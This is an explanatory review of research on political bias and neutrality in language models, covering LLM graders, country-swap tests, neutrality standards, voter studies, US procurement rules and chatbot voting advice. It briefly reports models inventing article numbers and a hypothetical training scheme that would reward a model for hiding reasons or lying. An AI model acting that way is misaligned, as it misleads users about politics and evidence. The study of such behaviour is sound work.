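Graders can be checked against people, but the result depends on which people and on what the comparison measures. Fu and colleagues, who studied how a user's identity and opinions affect political comments, had three volunteers from their laboratory rate 100 comments from left to right. The volunteers' average ratings had a correlation of 0.626 with the average scores of the three graders, so the graders' scores account for about 39% of the variation in the human ratings (0.626 squared). The researchers chose the comments from the condition in which the graders agreed least, so the graders may match people more closely in other conditions.

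The correlation of 0.626 can't reveal a lean the graders share, because it would be the same if they had placed every comment three points too far left. Fu and colleagues avoid this problem by focusing on how much scores change between conditions. Subtracting one score from another removes a constant error, but not one that grows when, for example, a comment sounds conservative.

A grader's agreement with people should also be judged against how well people agree with each other. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) measured both. The study gave seven open-weight models invented scenarios in which one country violates international law by attacking or harming another, then swapped the two countries and kept every other fact the same. The models had to classify the act, rate its severity, or defend one side. Claude Opus 4.5 compared each pair of replies and scored differences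 in loaded language, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and responsibility from 0 to 3 each, for a total of up to 15. The study tested no Claude models, so Opus 4.5 did not grade its own replies.

Every model treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than fictional or uncontested ones, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. The totals are harder to interpret because replies differ even when the countries stay the same. When the researchers reworded only the opening line of the prompt, pairs of replies still scored 2.54 on average, compared with 3.78 for the same scenarios with the countries swapped. About two-thirds of the measured "bias" was therefore ordinary variation between two replies. Claude gave a pair the same total in both presentation orders only 44% of the time, so the researchers averaged the totals from both orders for every pair.

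Two master's students then scored 50 pairs without seeing the graders' verdicts. Half the pairs were a random sample, and the other half were those on which Claude and a second grader, GLM-4.7, disagreed most. The table gives weighted kappas, which treat a near miss as better than a wide one:

| Comparison | All 50 pairs | Random half |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with the students | 0.50 | 0.69 |
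| GLM-4.7 with the students | 0.33 | 0.66 |

On typical pairs, Claude's agreement with the students was fairly close to their agreement with each other, although with only 25 pairs the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.81. On the disputed half, Claude's agreement with the students fell to 0.24, while the students still agreed with each other at 0.67. This suggests that the graders disagreed because at least one of them was getting the cases wrong, and not just because the cases were ambiguous.

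The two graders ranked the seven models almost identically (rank correlation 0.93), though GLM-4.7 rated each model 1.5 to 2.2 points more biased than the other grader did. The students' ratings fell between the two graders' scores. As with the questionnaires, the ranking of models is much better supported than any model's distance from zero.

### Hiding the countries' names

A grader could be biased about the countries, just as the models it grades could be. To test for this, Abboud and colleagues replaced the country names in 1,050 pairs with "Country X" and "Country Y", also replaced capitals, leaders and other identifying details, and graded the pairs again. Claude's scores fell by only 0.25 points for the countries in conflict or tension and 0.05 for the fictional ones, and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

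The direction of the bias was less stable. For 11 of 24 countries, including Israel, the United States and South Korea, the share of pairs that favoured the country moved towards an even split once the names disappeared. For others, such as Ukraine, it barely moved:

| Country | Share of pairs favouring it, names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 78% | 50% |
| United States | 79% | 54% |
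| South Korea | 84% | 65% |
| Ukraine | 82% | 72% |

A grader can evidently judge consistently how differently a model treated the countries, while its judgment of which one the model favoured depends on knowing which countries they are. Claude's own views of the countries may have affected its verdicts, or it may have used legitimate background knowledge that the masking removed. The experiment can't separate the two. The shares for individual countries rest on small numbers of pairs, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall shift.

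Hiding the names is also easier in this study than it would be in domestic politics. A grader can assess an invasion of Country Y by Country X without knowing which countries they are, but it can still infer the side behind a speech for gun control when the word "Democrat" is deleted.

### Grokipedia, Wikipedia and the definition of neutrality

All these graders need to be told what to look for, and the instructions contain a view of what neutrality is. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) made their view explicit in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, which compares Wikipedia with the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 as a more neutral alternative. Grok writes Grokipedia's articles. Four graders read articles from both encyclopedias about 1,394 members of government and rated each article from "strongly biased against" to "strongly biased in favor" of its subject. The prompt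 defined a neutral text using ideas from Wikipedia's own policy, such as presenting significant viewpoints fairly and proportionally, keeping facts apart from opinions, and avoiding judgemental language.

| Grader | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% |
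| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.2% | 89.7% |

All four graders, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral, so favouritism can't explain the result. But given the same definition, Claude found bias in 85% of Grokipedia's articles and DeepSeek in only 16%. The study's overall figure of 39% averages four very different standards, and a different choice of graders would have changed it greatly.

The language models rated Grokipedia's articles as kinder to politicians from economically right-wing parties. Graders with a shared left-wing lean might report the same thing, but they should also find Wikipedia's articles about those politicians too kind. For Wikipedia, the relationship between the ratings and the parties' economic positions was almost exactly zero, so a simple shared lean is an unlikely explanation. Vlahos and colleagues did not compare any of the ratings with human judgements.

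A definition borrowed from Wikipedia could give Wikipedia an advantage. To check, the researchers removed the definition from the prompt and graded 100 pairs of articles again. The labels stayed the same in 86.25% of cases, and only about 4% changed between favourable and unfavourable. The definition therefore seems to have mattered much less than the choice of grader. But raw agreement overstates consistency here too, because DeepSeek rated 86.9% of all articles neutral, and at that rate it would match its own earlier labels about 76% of the time by chance.

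The shorter prompt also kept much of the definition, describing a "fully neutral" article as one with balanced treatment of controversies, a neutral tone and no systematic positive or negative framing. A grader whose training data included Wikipedia's policy may also apply it without being instructed to.

Replacing the definition with a rival one would be a stronger test. For example, an article about a minister whose career ended in a bribery conviction might give most of its space to the trial. The article may be neutral under a rule of proportional coverage, since most sources discuss the trial, but it is biased against the minister under a rule that favourable and unfavourable material should balance. Even if every grader using the same rule applied it perfectly and reached the same verdict, someone would still have to choose the rule.

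## What counts as neutral, and what human readers find

Anyone who wants a neutral model has at least six rules to choose from, and there is a serious case for each.

The midpoint of a political scale is the easiest standard of neutrality to apply. Researchers fix the scale before they see any answers, they measure every model against the same zero, and a company can't move it after an embarrassing result. But different questionnaires put zero in different places. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) raise a deeper objection in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, that the moderate views between left and right are also a political position.

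Neutral can also be defined as the average opinion of the people who use the model, instead of the zero point set by a test's author. This has democratic appeal, since nobody elected the test's author, but public opinion changes. A model that followed the American average would have switched sides on same-sex marriage at some point in the past thirty years, even if there had been no new arguments.

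Equal treatment, the standard behind the companies' matched-prompt tests, does not require defining a political centre, because users choose which position to argue. For the same reason, it gives little guidance when a user asks an open question.

A fourth standard is to include all serious views. John Stuart Mill wanted people to hear opposing opinions in their most plausible and persuasive form, because someone who has heard only one case can't judge it. But it is hard to decide which views are serious. Stray and colleagues suggest deciding by group size, so that if an answer has room for four positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least a quarter of the population gets one. Because this rule selects views by how many people hold them, it includes popular mistakes and may exclude well-argued minority views.

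When neutrality is defined as approval from both sides, readers decide whether a text is neutral. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) bases this standard on Wikipedia's policy that the parties to a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately, even though they still disagree with each other. The aim is a source of information that opponents can share.

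The last standard is accuracy, whichever side it helps. A model that slants the evidence to look balanced fails a user who asks what a policy would do. Stray objects that a text can mislead using only true statements, by leaving out key facts or picking unusual examples.

Stray also considers a standard under which a model should never change anyone's political opinions. A developer could train for this by surveying users before and after conversations and penalising any shift. But people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, and this training would reward a model for hiding those reasons or lying about them.

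### One answer, six verdicts

Suppose an American asks a chatbot whether the country should tax corporate carbon emissions, and it answers: "Human activity is warming the climate. A carbon tax would cut emissions by making fossil fuels more expensive, and it would raise energy bills unless the government returned the money. Supporters think the cut is worth the cost, and opponents don't." Suppose also that 60% of the public favours the tax and 40% opposes it, so average opinion is 0.2 on a scale from −1 (opposed) to 1 (in favour).

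| Standard | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Midpoint | Neutral, because the answer takes no position on the tax and scores 0 |
| Public opinion | Slightly towards the opponents, because 0 is below 0.2 |
| Equal treatment | No verdict until someone compares the help that each side gets |
| All serious views | Incomplete, because some people would rather regulate emissions or subsidise nuclear power, and others doubt that humans are warming the climate |
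| Approval from both sides | No verdict until both sides rate it |
| Accuracy | Acceptable, if the claims about emissions and bills are right |

Adding a paragraph giving the views of people who doubt human-caused warming would make the answer more inclusive and would probably please more opponents of the tax. If the paragraph presented their doubts as equally well supported, it would also make the answer less accurate. The standards require different texts, so a developer can't satisfy everyone with one answer.

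### What American readers saw

In a study published in May 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed Americans pairs of anonymous answers from 24 models and asked which party each answer favoured. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people on 30 political topics, or 18 per person.

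Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The perceived slant was four times as large for OpenAI as for Google. On average, participants' ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Participants saw the second-largest left slant in the models of Elon Musk's xAI, which promotes them as unbiased. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the ranking is out of date.

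One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. An Alibaba model answered that abolition would promote fairness and show that human life is always valuable. It did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers saw this answer as left-leaning. When the researchers told a Google model to be neutral, it gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

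Across the study, telling the models to be neutral reduced the slant that participants perceived, particularly among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. Participants also rated the neutral answers higher in quality. These answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides".

The Democrats' judgements are the most convincing part of the evidence. Strong partisans tend to see even careful coverage as biased against their own side, which researchers call the hostile media effect. That bias alone would have led Republicans to report a left slant and Democrats a right slant, but many Democrats reported a left slant.

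Readers' perceptions of slant are weaker evidence about what an answer should have contained. Hall accepts that readers may find a false answer neutral and a correct one slanted. Such misjudgments probably explain little of the researchers' result, because most of the topics they chose depend on values, but they would matter a great deal for questions about vaccines or election fraud. Readers also can't notice when an answer leaves out something they don't know about, such as a study.

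The same problem affects the neutrality instruction. An answer can call an issue complex, recommend careful consideration and still give one side all the good evidence. The drop in perceived slant could therefore come from fairer content, a more cautious tone or both. Hall also warns that neutral answers may reinforce the status quo. As of 2025, Hall thought models could not predict readers' perceptions accurately enough to replace surveys.

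### Maximum equal approval

A model could avoid any perceived slant by refusing to answer, so Stray and colleagues look for answers that people on both sides approve of. Let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval of an answer on the two sides of an issue, from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer has higher approval on one side without lower approval on the other. Stray and colleagues define the neutral answer as the one on the frontier with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|, and call this maximum equal approval.

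Here are four invented answers to the carbon-tax question:

| Answer | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes |
| B | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.02 | Yes |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | No |
| D | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.36 | Yes |

B wins. Both sides like it better than C, which removes C from the frontier, and it has the smallest gap of the remaining three answers. A rule that considered only equality would choose C, which has no gap. The winner also depends on which answers the researchers tested. Without B, C would have been on the frontier and won, although neither side likes it much.

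The study, published in May 2026, used ten Reddit posts on each of 20 divisive American issues, ranging from strongly for a policy to strongly against it. Five models answered every post in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote three more answers to each post, one for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs, which brought the total to 1,600 answers. Each of the 7,434 participants gave their own position on four issues, then read one answer about each without knowing where it came from. They rated each answer on seven statements, for a total of 208,152 ratings.

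| Answer | Conservative side's approval | Liberal side's approval | Issues on which it had maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
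| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

These scores are averages on a scale where "neither agree nor disagree" counts as 0.5 and "agree" as 0.75, not percentages of people. Even the balanced answers averaged slightly below "agree". They still scored 0.08 higher than GPT-5.4's default answers among conservatives and only 0.03 lower among liberals. In each group, they scored 0.06 lower than an answer written entirely for that group's side.

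Participants' agreement that an answer was *fair* fell even less, by at most 2% between one-sided and balanced answers. People who would rather read their own side's case can still recognise that a balanced answer is fair. This question is also closer to Stray's original 2025 proposal, which was to ask whether an answer fairly includes the reader's view among others.

Balanced answers did much worse on some issues, losing 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on shifting police funding to social services. The researchers attribute these losses to readers who objected to including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". No balanced answer will satisfy such readers, so a developer has to decide whether to give them one anyway.

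For four of the five models, the default answers leaned liberal, meaning that liberals liked them better than conservatives did. Grok's average gap was as small as that of the balanced answers, but, as with answer C, both sides approved of its answers less. Grok's answers reached the frontier on only one of the 20 issues. Despite the small average gap, they also leaned in different directions on different issues. They did better with liberals on abortion and universal basic income, and better with conservatives on deportation and taxes on the wealthy. On school vouchers and hate speech, most models' default answers did better with conservatives.

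Stray and colleagues acknowledge that an answer can win approval without being true. They expect readers to penalize misleading arguments from the other side, which should make the winning answer more accurate, but they leave testing this to future research. The mechanism would also fail where both sides share a mistake, because neither would have a reason to object. Each participant read only one answer per issue, so a small loss of approval in the survey doesn't show whether people would keep using a balanced chatbot for months when a more agreeable one is available.

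### Whether honest models must lean left

Someone who holds the accuracy standard could accept all these findings and still deny that anything is wrong. Hagendorff (2025) goes further in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, arguing that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left.

Hagendorff argues that the moral values and the honesty developers ask of models both make them lean left. Developers' guidelines emphasise avoiding harm and treating people fairly, which are central to liberal morality, but do not mention loyalty, authority or sanctity, to which conservatives give more weight. Honesty requires a model to follow the best evidence, and people on the far right more often reject the expert consensus on climate change and vaccines. Hagendorff concludes that researchers who call this lean a bias are arguing against alignment,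 the effort to make models harmless, helpful and honest.

For the factual part, Hagendorff cites an experiment by Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained three sizes of Pythia, an early open model, separately on four collections of true and false statements, producing 12 reward models meant to give true statements higher scores. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view of the same topic. Eleven of the 12 models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and larger models usually favored them more strongly. The training data contained very little political material, and the researchers had removed what they found.

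The results by topic fit poorly with Hagendorff's explanation that truthful models side with the scientific consensus on issues such as climate. In the truth-trained models, labour unions added 0.182 to the tilt towards left-leaning statements, while climate change added only 0.016, which is indistinguishable from zero. On taxes and the death penalty, the models tended to prefer the right-leaning statements. If respect for science were the main cause, climate change should be among the topics that add most to the tilt. A collection of science questions also cannot settle the merits of labour unions.

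Fulay and colleagues could not identify the cause. They used a simple model based only on short sequences of words to test whether true statements and left-leaning statements merely share a style, and found little support for this in three of the four collections. Another possibility is that GPT-3.5, which wrote the political statements, made the left-leaning ones sound more plausible. Neuman and colleagues also consider the causes of the models' liberal orientation unclear.

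The moral part of Hagendorff's argument shows at most that today's guidelines favour the left. Developers chose which values to include, and they could add respect for tradition or authority without asking models to lie. Avoiding harm also doesn't always favour one side. Opponents of abortion think it harms a child, and opponents of a carbon tax worry about families who can't pay their heating bills. Hagendorff also cites research that links left-leaning governments to better public health and lower inequality, but these correlations can't show that the left is right about a particular bill.

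There are also practical counterexamples to Hagendorff's argument. In the Swedish election study, Grok 4.3 leaned clearly conservative on gender and immigration, and the Center for AI Safety's training made a small model much more even-handed. Hagendorff could reply that such models are less well aligned. That reply works for a model that has become even-handed by repeating falsehoods, but not for one that describes the evidence correctly and declines to say whether a cut in emissions is worth higher bills.

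The argument is partly right. The carbon-tax answer begins by stating that human activity is warming the climate. An honest answer has to include that statement, so a test that counts it as a left-wing opinion will find a lean in any honest model. But a model that goes on to recommend the tax adds a value judgement that doesn't follow from the science of warming.

### Neutrality as a matter of degree

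Hagendorff considers neutrality neither feasible nor desirable. Fisher and colleagues agree that complete neutrality is impossible but think developers should still try to approximate it.

The argument that neutrality is impossible starts with the values neutrality rests on, such as tolerance, which some political views reject. Staying silent isn't neutral either, because doing nothing tends to favour the stronger side. Nobody could verify complete neutrality, since the full consequences of an answer are uncertain and a developer's true intentions are hidden. Even a model whose answers are balanced on average can produce a biased one by chance.

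Fisher and colleagues then describe eight ways to approximate neutrality. For a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information that avoids the question, present all reasonable viewpoints, or label its answer as biased. For a whole system, the developer can give all users much the same answer, match each user with a model that shares their views, or publish the model's leanings. The eighth is a market with many different models.

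No approximation of neutrality does well on all five of the researchers' criteria (usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control). Refusing to answer is safe, clear and fair, but it doesn't help the user. Even a purely factual answer can imply an opinion. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model gives the current share, it may seem to endorse that figure.

Two of the approximations contradict each other. Giving everyone the same answer would rule out the shifts that Törnberg and Schimmel measured when they introduced the asker as a conservative Republican, whereas matching each user with a like-minded model would produce such shifts on purpose. A developer can therefore make a model more neutral in one sense and less neutral in another with the same change. Neutrality may be a matter of degree, as the philosopher Joseph Raz argued, but we can't say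 how neutral a model is without first specifying which kind of neutrality we mean.

### What the US government asks of its suppliers

In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that models answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models are nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

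The order covers government purchases, not the chatbots that companies sell to the public. Suppliers can meet its requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as system prompts and evaluations. If an agency cancels a contract because the supplier did not comply and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency must charge the supplier for the cost of removing the model.

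*AI's Political Architecture* criticized the administration for not explaining how to define or measure ideological bias. The December 2025 guidance partly did so. In that memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies to update their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026 and to request at least four things from suppliers: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, resources for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies that want more can ask for the results of bias tests, such as those using pairs of political prompts. The memo sets no pass mark, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

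Individual agencies have written their own versions. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a contract clause that bars a model's default answers from promoting or disadvantaging any party, ideology or viewpoint. Suppliers must test for systematic bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and check every year that the model still complies.

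The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, has moved the other way. Its June 2026 draft kept the two principles but dropped an earlier reference to DEI, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The version that took effect in October also mostly drops the principles' name and the ban on partisan judgements, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Suppliers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately. The government may still test the models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time.

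The Pentagon issued its own guidance memo the day after that clause took effect. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the memo calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and includes template contract language that each part of the department can adapt.

These rules combine several standards without ranking them. Truth-seeking is the accuracy standard, and paired prompts test equal treatment. The order's ban on partisan judgements concerns developers' intent, which Fisher and colleagues consider impossible to establish fully. A lean that a model picked up by accident from its training text would not violate that ban, but it could violate the Energy Department's clause, which covers any systematic tendency to favour a viewpoint. The order's definition of neutrality is also odd because its only named example of a dogma comes from one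 side of American politics.

The rules conflict most clearly when a viewpoint includes a factual claim. If an Energy Department employee asked about carbon taxes and received the answer above, its first sentence would meet the clause's accuracy requirement but disadvantage the viewpoint that humans are not warming the climate. The clause doesn't specify which requirement takes priority.

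## Chatbot verdicts on policies, parties and experts

An accuracy requirement is easiest to enforce where someone can check the answer. If a chatbot places one senator to the right of another, anyone can compare their voting records. Voting advice is harder to check because, although parties publish their positions, there is no published answer to which party is right for a given voter. Verdicts on policies, and on which experts to believe about them, mix forecasts with values.

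### Placing politicians and agencies on a scale

Political scientists often use NOMINATE, a statistical method, to map members of the US Congress by their recorded votes. The map's main dimension runs from liberal to conservative. In 2024, O'Hagan and Schein asked GPT to place senators on an ideological scale. The results correlated highly with that dimension, according to Wu's *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025).

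Wu's own test concerned federal agencies, which have no voting record. The most recent conventional measure comes from a 2014 survey, in which federal executives classified agencies' policy views as liberal, conservative or neither. Wu took 123 agencies, formed all 7,503 possible pairs, and asked three open models three times which agency in each pair "is perceived to be more liberal". A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turned the choices into scores:

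log(odds that agency i is chosen over agency j) = λᵢ − λⱼ

Here λ is an agency's score. If one agency scores two points higher than another, the odds of the model choosing it are e², or about 7.4 to 1, so it should do so 88% of the time.

The scores correlated with the survey at 0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.82 for Phi-4 and 0.80 for Mistral Small 3. Llama's scores put the Environmental Protection Agency among the most liberal agencies and the immigration enforcement agency among the most conservative.

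Wu wanted to study the mass layoffs of federal employees in early 2025. Experts surveyed afterwards would have known which agencies had lost staff, and this could have biased their answers. The three models were released before the layoffs began, so Wu could use their scores in place of an earlier expert survey, which nobody had run. The scores helped predict which agencies had layoffs, even after Wu accounted for budget and staff numbers.

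This is a good use of a language model because the survey and the model both measure reputation. Wu also describes such scores as much closer to perceptions than to behaviour. A model can reproduce the Environmental Protection Agency's reputation as liberal without any information about whether its air quality rules are worth their cost. Like Rozado's combined ranking of chatbots, the scores have no point that marks the political centre, so they can't show whether an agency is left or right of centre.

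### Recommending a party

To match a voter with a party, a chatbot needs an accurate record of the parties' positions and a sensible rule for comparing them with the voter's. Tests of voting advice usually check both at once.

Before the Dutch election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established voting advice applications, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports that the authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament. The authority announced that the chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in over 80% (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns: chatbots give biased voting advice*, 2025). *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy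 watchdog warns* (Dutch News, 2025) gives the split as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA.

Fifteen parties had won seats at the previous election. If each had the same number of profiles and was always the top recommendation for its own profiles, any two parties would together receive about 13% of the top recommendations.

The authority's project manager, Joost van der Burgt, suggested that a chatbot picks a party that fits the voter's side of the spectrum and seems like a safe choice. This could happen if the model predicts how such a person would vote instead of finding the best match. Suppose a voter's answers are twice as common among a small party's supporters as among a large party's, but the large party has five times as many supporters. For every two people with those answers who vote for the small party, five vote for the large one. A model that predicts votes would therefore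 name the large party, even though the small party is a better match for the voter.

But size and fame can't fully explain the results. The chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, although it is a fairly young right-wing party with less media coverage. They almost never put the Christian Democrats (CDA) first, even when a profile exactly matched the party's views.

A chatbot can sometimes disagree with StemWijzer without being wrong, because the closest party can depend on how an application measures distance, as in the earlier comparison of invented parties on two answer scales. But any reasonable rule should recommend the CDA to someone who agrees with that party on everything.

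A Danish research brief published in April 2026 found a similar pattern with newer models. In February and March, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues asked several leading models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to recommend parties for fictitious voters. They built these voters from real candidates' answers to a voting advice test. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, the models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

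The models' own answers to the political statements were at or to the left of the Danish centre, closest to parties such as the Social Democrats and The Alternative. But one of the three parties they favoured was Liberal Alliance, a free-market party on the right, so they were not simply recommending the parties they resembled. The other two come from the left and the centre, which fits van der Burgt's idea that one party absorbs the voters in each part of the spectrum. A political lean could still play some part, because the three parties that some models never put first are all on the right.

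In a Dutch survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

### Reporting what a party wants

Reporting a party's position is simpler than recommending a party, and the result is easier to check. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evaluations by Ilias Chalkidis and by Ina Dormuth's group that found deviations of 25 to 54% from official positions. Some of these evaluations tested complete systems, in which an error can come from the search that fetches the documents or from the model that reads them.

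Peters and colleagues isolated the model's part by choosing the documents themselves. They took party positions from the German and Dutch voting advice applications for the 2025 elections and gave them to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash in May and June 2026. Three smaller models graded whether each answer was faithful to the evidence, free of slanted language, and no more or less confident than the evidence justified. The average scores for Germany were:

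| Evidence given to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| A clear passage on the party's position | 97% |
| The same passage among irrelevant ones | within 1 point of 97% |
| An opposing party's position under this party's name | within 1 point of 97% |
| No relevant passage | 86% |
| A vague passage | 85% |
| Two contradictory passages | 80% |

For the swapped positions, the researchers replaced each party's position with that of its ideologically most distant opponent, and the models mostly presented it as the party's own. They scored high because the test measures faithfulness to the documents, but a chatbot that finds a false web page about a party would probably repeat it just as faithfully.

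When there was no relevant passage, GPT-5.4 always declined to give a position. Claude and Qwen nearly always noted that the evidence was missing, but often answered from memory anyway. Claude's answers from memory matched the party's real position 93% of the time, and Qwen's 79%. The test counts these answers as failures, though a voter might reasonably prefer a 93% chance of the right answer, clearly marked as coming from memory, to no answer. Both figures probably depend on timing, because the models' training data ended close to the elections. They would be lower if parties had changed their positions since then.

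Vague and contradictory passages are more dangerous because the models often answered confidently without mentioning the problem. When two German passages conflicted, GPT and Qwen often adopted whichever came first, but they did not do this with Dutch passages.

When the evidence was clear, the models treated the German parties about equally, with scores of 94 to 99%. But they tended to soften strong political language, particularly from the far-right AfD and the left-wing Die Linke. The AfD's score on softening improved most when the researchers hid the party names, so the name seems to have contributed. Someone comparing parties with a chatbot may therefore find them more alike than their manifestos are. The graders agreed less about softening than about other kinds of slant, and nobody checked their verdicts against human ratings.

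Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that people should ask chatbots about parties instead of asking them for recommendations. The results above support this advice if the chatbot is given the party's manifesto and the user can see the passage it relied on.

### Judging a policy

Lawmakers also publish their reasons for a bill, so researchers can compare a model's reasoning with theirs. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) asked six models to write the most likely official explanatory memorandum for each of 15 Romanian law proposals. A grader then compared 450 of these texts with the real memoranda and scored them from 1 to 5. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-chat and GPT-5-mini each averaged about 4.6 for overall closeness, and the three Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.00.

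The models did well on routine bills, such as those that put EU directives into national law, but they invented plausible reasons on politically unusual ones. Haiku scored higher for finding the right kinds of argument (4.45) than for getting the details right (4.09), and it made up article numbers and institutional references.

Lucau and Voicu conclude that a model's ignorance of the local context is a greater risk to legislators than a stable ideological bias. The invented reasons are good evidence of ignorance. But the study is a weak test of bias, because a model with strong political preferences could still predict an opponent's reasons accurately.

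A high score also doesn't show that a model is a good judge of legislation. An explanatory memorandum argues for a bill and is written by people who want it to pass. A model that predicts a memorandum's promise of 10,000 jobs gets full marks even if the jobs never appear. As with the federal agencies, the models had to know what people in politics think, but not whether those people are right.

Testing a model's judgement requires forecasts of what a policy will do. Researchers can score these with the Brier score:

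Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecast's score is (p − o)², where p is the probability the model gave an event and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that washing machines will cost at least 5% more one year after a new tariff. If they do, it scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and if they don't, it scores 0.64. A model that always answers 50% scores 0.25, so a useful forecaster has to average less than that over many forecasts.

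The model has to make its forecast before the outcome is known. Otherwise it may repeat a result from its training data, as GPT-5.4 may have done with the Swiss referendums. Even an accurate forecast that washing machines would become more expensive leaves some doubt about the tariff's effect, because prices might have risen without it. To estimate that effect, an economist would need a comparison, such as the prices of similar appliances that the tariff didn't cover.

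A chatbot that recommends a steel tariff ranks some aims above others, such as steel jobs above cheaper cars, even if its answer doesn't include the ranking. Outcomes can't show whether such a ranking is right.

The wording of a question can set the policy goal before a chatbot answers. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs on most of the world. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* reports that observers worked out a formula that reproduced the rates, then noticed that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to "solve" trade deficits. The formula essentially divides the US trade deficit with a country by US imports from that country and halves the result. If a poor country sells the United States $100 million of goods and buys $10 million, the US deficit is 90% of imports and the tariff is 45%.

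The match doesn't prove that officials consulted a chatbot, since people could easily arrive at such simple arithmetic themselves. Agreement between chatbots counts for little here, because a question about solving a deficit assumes that the deficit is a problem, and every answer that supplies the formula rests on that assumption.

### Judging sources and experts

People who can't check a forecast often consider who made it. Researchers test whether language models do the same by changing a text's stated author while keeping the text fixed.

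In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Germani and Spitale had o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral write 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement once with no stated author and once with each of nine stated authors, such as "a person from China" or another language model, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

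Without a stated author, average agreement was over 90% for every pairing of models. Agreement fell for all four models when the stated author was a person from China. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, showed the largest drop, about 6%. On international relations, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24% and Grok's by 14%, while Mistral's drop was not statistically significant.

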